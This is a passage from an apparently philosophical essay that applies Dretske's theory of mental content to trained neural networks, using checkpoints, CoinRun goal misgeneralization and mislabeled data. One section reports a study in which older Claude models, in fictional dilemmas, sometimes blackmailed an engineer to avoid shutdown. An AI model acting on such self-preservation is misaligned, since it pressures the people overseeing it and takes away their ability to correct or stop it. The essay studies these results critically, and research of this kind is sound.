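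By 2026 many deployed systems could also change without updates to their weights. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many AI systems now combine one or more language models with external memory, document retrieval, and tools such as programs that run code. If such a system records that the animals in a user's shed are shrews, and reads this note when it next receives a photograph from the shed, its answer may change. They ask whether content then belongs to the language model, to a planning component, or to the whole system over time. If it belongs to the whole system, learning does not end with the last weight update.

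### When content is settled

Even if the weights stop changing for good, it doesn't follow that content is settled at that moment. Engineers may stop training because the network has reached a target or because they have run out of money. The last update is as arbitrary an endpoint as Clara's last lesson before her teacher fell ill.

R's content might be settled before training ends. Suppose that, from update 100,000 onwards, R responds only to mice when the photographs are clear. The remaining 20,000 updates teach the network to distinguish dog breeds, and they change many weights but not R's responses. It would be strange to say that R's content was unsettled until the network had learned to distinguish dog breeds.

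Content might also depend on what happens after the weights stop changing. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), the functions that matter for content in an AI system come from what people design, deploy or use it for, not from its training history. On this view, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only involved predicting text. A part of the chatbot gets its function from what it contributes to that task.

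The engineers don't need to know what a part does for it to have a function. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form fracture-resistant structures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The paper argues that the minerals therefore had the function of forming these structures.

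Suppose one customer uses the animal network to look for mice in kitchens, and another uses it to count all the small mammals in a field, treating every answer of "mouse" as one small mammal. On this view, R might mean "mouse" for the first customer and something broader for the second, although both use the same weights. The date of the last update would then not determine what R means for either customer.

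The paper's main argument for preferring this view is that researchers who look inside AI models usually want to know how the parts contribute to the work people now give the model, whatever role those parts had in training. This is a good reason if the aim is to describe a tool. It does not help Dretske, because he could not appeal to anyone's intentions, but a theory that covers only AI systems can assume them. The view also leaves a version of the disjunction problem. R might help find mice in kitchens just by responding to mouse-like shapes. If so, its response to a shrew would not show that it had failed.

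Fixing the weights also shows that the date when training stopped contributes little to R's content. From Friday onwards, the network's responses to any given photograph stay the same. If R's content depends on those responses, we can study the weights without knowing that date. If it depends on the feedback that shaped R, we need a record of the training, not just the date of the last update, which is only when the feedback ended.

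Butlin judges whether a system is an agent by how it learned. On his view, a system that learned by trial and error is still an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. If engineers train a second system simply to copy the first one's behaviour, Butlin does not count the copy as an agent, even though both may respond in the same way to every input. This resembles Dretske's view that Anna and Ben can mean different things although they respond to the same animals. Butlin adds that a system becomes an agent gradually as it learns, so his view does not need to specify a date when it became one.

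### Running Fodor's test

Fodor's more serious objection was that the shrew would have set off R during training too. For a child, this is a reasonable guess, but nobody can take her back to her last lesson and show her a shrew to check. Engineers can do almost exactly that with a network by loading the last checkpoint, showing it the blurred photograph from the week after release, and seeing whether R occurs.

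The last checkpoint and the released network have the same weights, so the same input produces the same activity in both. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for them we should compare word probabilities.) Any photograph that sets off R in use would therefore have set it off at the end of training. Fodor had to stipulate this in 1984, but here it follows from how the program works.

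Being able to check Fodor's premise therefore does not refute it. Dretske's defence for a learner whose eyesight has failed since her training is also unavailable here, because a network with fixed weights does not change in that way. Its mistakes in use all come from dispositions it had when training stopped. Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* describes a basic deep network as having a large set of dispositions, acquired in training, to produce certain outputs for certain inputs. Fodor's objection relied on dispositions of this kind.

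Earlier checkpoints could give a different result. Perhaps the blurred shrew set off R at update 120,000 but not at update 110,000, because some of the last updates made R respond to a wider range of blurred shapes. Dretske could then say that R did not respond to the shrew for part of the learning period. But he would have to explain why update 110,000 should count for more than update 120,000, which brings back the problem of dates.

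It is also easier to say what could have appeared in a network's training than in a child's lessons. Suppose the network's training set contains 50,000 photographs, of which 400 show mice and none shows a shrew, and the program draws every example from this set. The probability that it draws a shrew during training is 0. If R occurs during training in response to the 400 photographs of mice and to no others, the probability of a mouse, given R, is 1 in that period.

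Dretske could treat the choice of photographs as a channel condition and conclude that R carried the information "mouse". But his rule would then pick out those 400 files as the content, just as it picked out 400 particular mice when we counted only the actual lessons. To avoid this, we have to consider photographs that the engineers could have collected but did not. The training set does not determine whether those photographs should show only more mice or also shrews.

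R might instead represent something causally closer to it than an animal. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the light reflected from a dog and the image it forms on the retina also lie on the causal path to a state's activation, and asks why the state should represent the dog rather than one of these. For the animal network, the pattern of pixels in a photograph is another candidate. If R means "this pattern of pixels", its response to the blurred shrew is not a mistake, because the shrew produced a pattern of that sort. Running the checkpoint again cannot rule out this reading, since the checkpoint receives only pixels.

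### The coin at the end of the level

In a well-known experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) tested a trained agent on inputs that its training had left out. The agent was a network that controlled the character in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the character starts on the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which gives the network rewards instead of correct answers and makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards.

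During training, a program generated new levels for the agent but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at getting there. Langosco and colleagues then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later study, gives figures for a similar experiment. Its agent trained on 100,000 levels and got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and moved past it, but an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. The study suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

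The agent may have learned to go to the coin, in which case it was wrong about where the coin was in the test levels. Or it may have learned to go right, in which case it succeeded every time it reached the end. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training. Langosco and colleagues favour the second, "move right".

The case for misrepresentation is easier to assess in one part of the agent, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, the part that chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

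Suppose that during training the critic's estimate was high only near the end of a level, where there was always a coin. The probability that a coin was near, given a high estimate, was then 1, so Dretske's rule seems to give a high estimate a content such as "there is a coin by the end wall". In a test level with the coin elsewhere, the estimate is high by a bare end wall, which makes this content false.

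A wall without a coin sets off H, and this test is like Dretske's with rust and air. The weights were the same at the end of training, so we know a bare wall would have set off H then too. By Dretske's reasoning, H responded to the features of the end of the level, not those of the coin. It therefore carried the information that the end was near, so H was true in the test level.

The program that generated the levels could not put a coin in the middle of one, just as no shrew could reach the island where the girl grew up, so the absence of coins there was not due to chance either. If we treat the coin's position as a channel condition, H did carry the information that a coin was near, but the critic had not become sensitive to coins.

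Dretske's later theory gives some support to the other reading. Only contact with the coin brought a reward, and we can state this fact about the game's program without mentioning what anyone wanted. So H may have the function of indicating coins. But every reward also came at the end of a level, and responding to the end of a level served the critic just as well in training. As with the switches in Stich's laboratory, the rewards do not determine which of these conditions H indicates.

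Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, the actor kept moving right and went through. The critic and the actor had trained on the same levels with the same rewards and stopped learning at the same moment, yet the critic responded to the wall while the actor favoured moving right. So we cannot determine what a learner came to respond to from a complete record of its training, even if we know exactly when the training ended.

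In another of their experiments, the unfamiliar object was more like the shrew. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where the red line was in the way. Its training had never separated the colour from the shape. Langosco and colleagues say that this is a failure if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. They are right to make it conditional, but a naturalist still has to explain what makes it true that the agent "was meant to" do one or the other.

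When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at getting it in the test levels. Suppose an agent that only moves right always survives and picks up a misplaced coin by accident half the time. It would still collect about 99% of the coins in this mixed training (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99). Missing the other 1% was apparently enough to make training favour pursuing the coin.

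*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and then varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level. An agent trained this way later found coins anywhere, including places where none had appeared during its training. Limited training therefore does not always produce a narrow response. Whether an unfamiliar input has the right effect depends on the particular network, and we usually have to test the network to find out.

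### Training on cases like the test

Such tests are only as informative as the inputs people choose. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models had sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%.

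They then rewrote the training examples so that the AI was more likely to discuss its ethics and values as well as act correctly. This reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits of other situations.

Training worked better with examples in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. With 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples, the model improved as much on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. It also did better on an older version of the audits.

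These experiments measured a model's behavior, not what its internal states represent, so they bear on Dretske's account only indirectly. But they do show how a test can fail to distinguish two things a model might have learned. A model would do well on the original test whether it had learned to behave well only in dilemmas of a familiar sort or more generally. The audits could distinguish these two cases because they used situations less like the training.

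They also show that training on the same correct actions can produce different dispositions. The AI behaved well in every example in both sets, but the result was 15% for the first set and about 3% for the rewritten one. A list of the actions that training encouraged would not have revealed this difference.

The same limitation applies to R. Dretske's definition allows no exceptions, so a single photograph of a shrew can show that R does not carry the information that there is a mouse. But testing can never show that R does carry it, because finite testing, like finite training, always leaves some cases out. These may include things that only this network would classify as mice.

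### Wrong labels

Training labels can also be wrong. Suppose that 400 photographs are labeled "mouse" but eight of them show shrews. If the network learns to produce R for all 400, the probability of a mouse, given R, is 0.98. On the 1981 account R then means "mouse or shrew", and the network is right about any shrew that triggers R later. If the network instead produces R only for the mice, the training program counts its answers to the eight shrew photographs as errors, because it compares answers only with the labels.

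We call those eight labels wrong by relying on what the people who wrote them meant by "mouse". A theory of content in AI systems can take that meaning for granted, but Dretske could not do so for the child whose teacher praised her for responding to five shrews.

Faulty feedback also occurs in practice. Kutasov and colleagues selected their training examples with a preference model, a network that scores responses and supplies the reward in later training. This worked even worse than their first attempt. They think this was because the preference model was itself poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas.

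Feedback on truthfulness raises the same difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière. People who rank a model's answers reward the ones they believe, and some of those will be false. So the model's function might be to produce true statements, or only to produce statements that such people accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have the function of representing the world without being accurate, and compare it to an animal that often reacts to absent predators. They could add that true answers usually earned their reward because they were true, much as the rabbits' neurons survived because of dogs rather than things that looked like dogs. But the rabbits gained nothing by avoiding things that merely looked like dogs, whereas the model earned the same reward for a false answer that people believed as for a true one.
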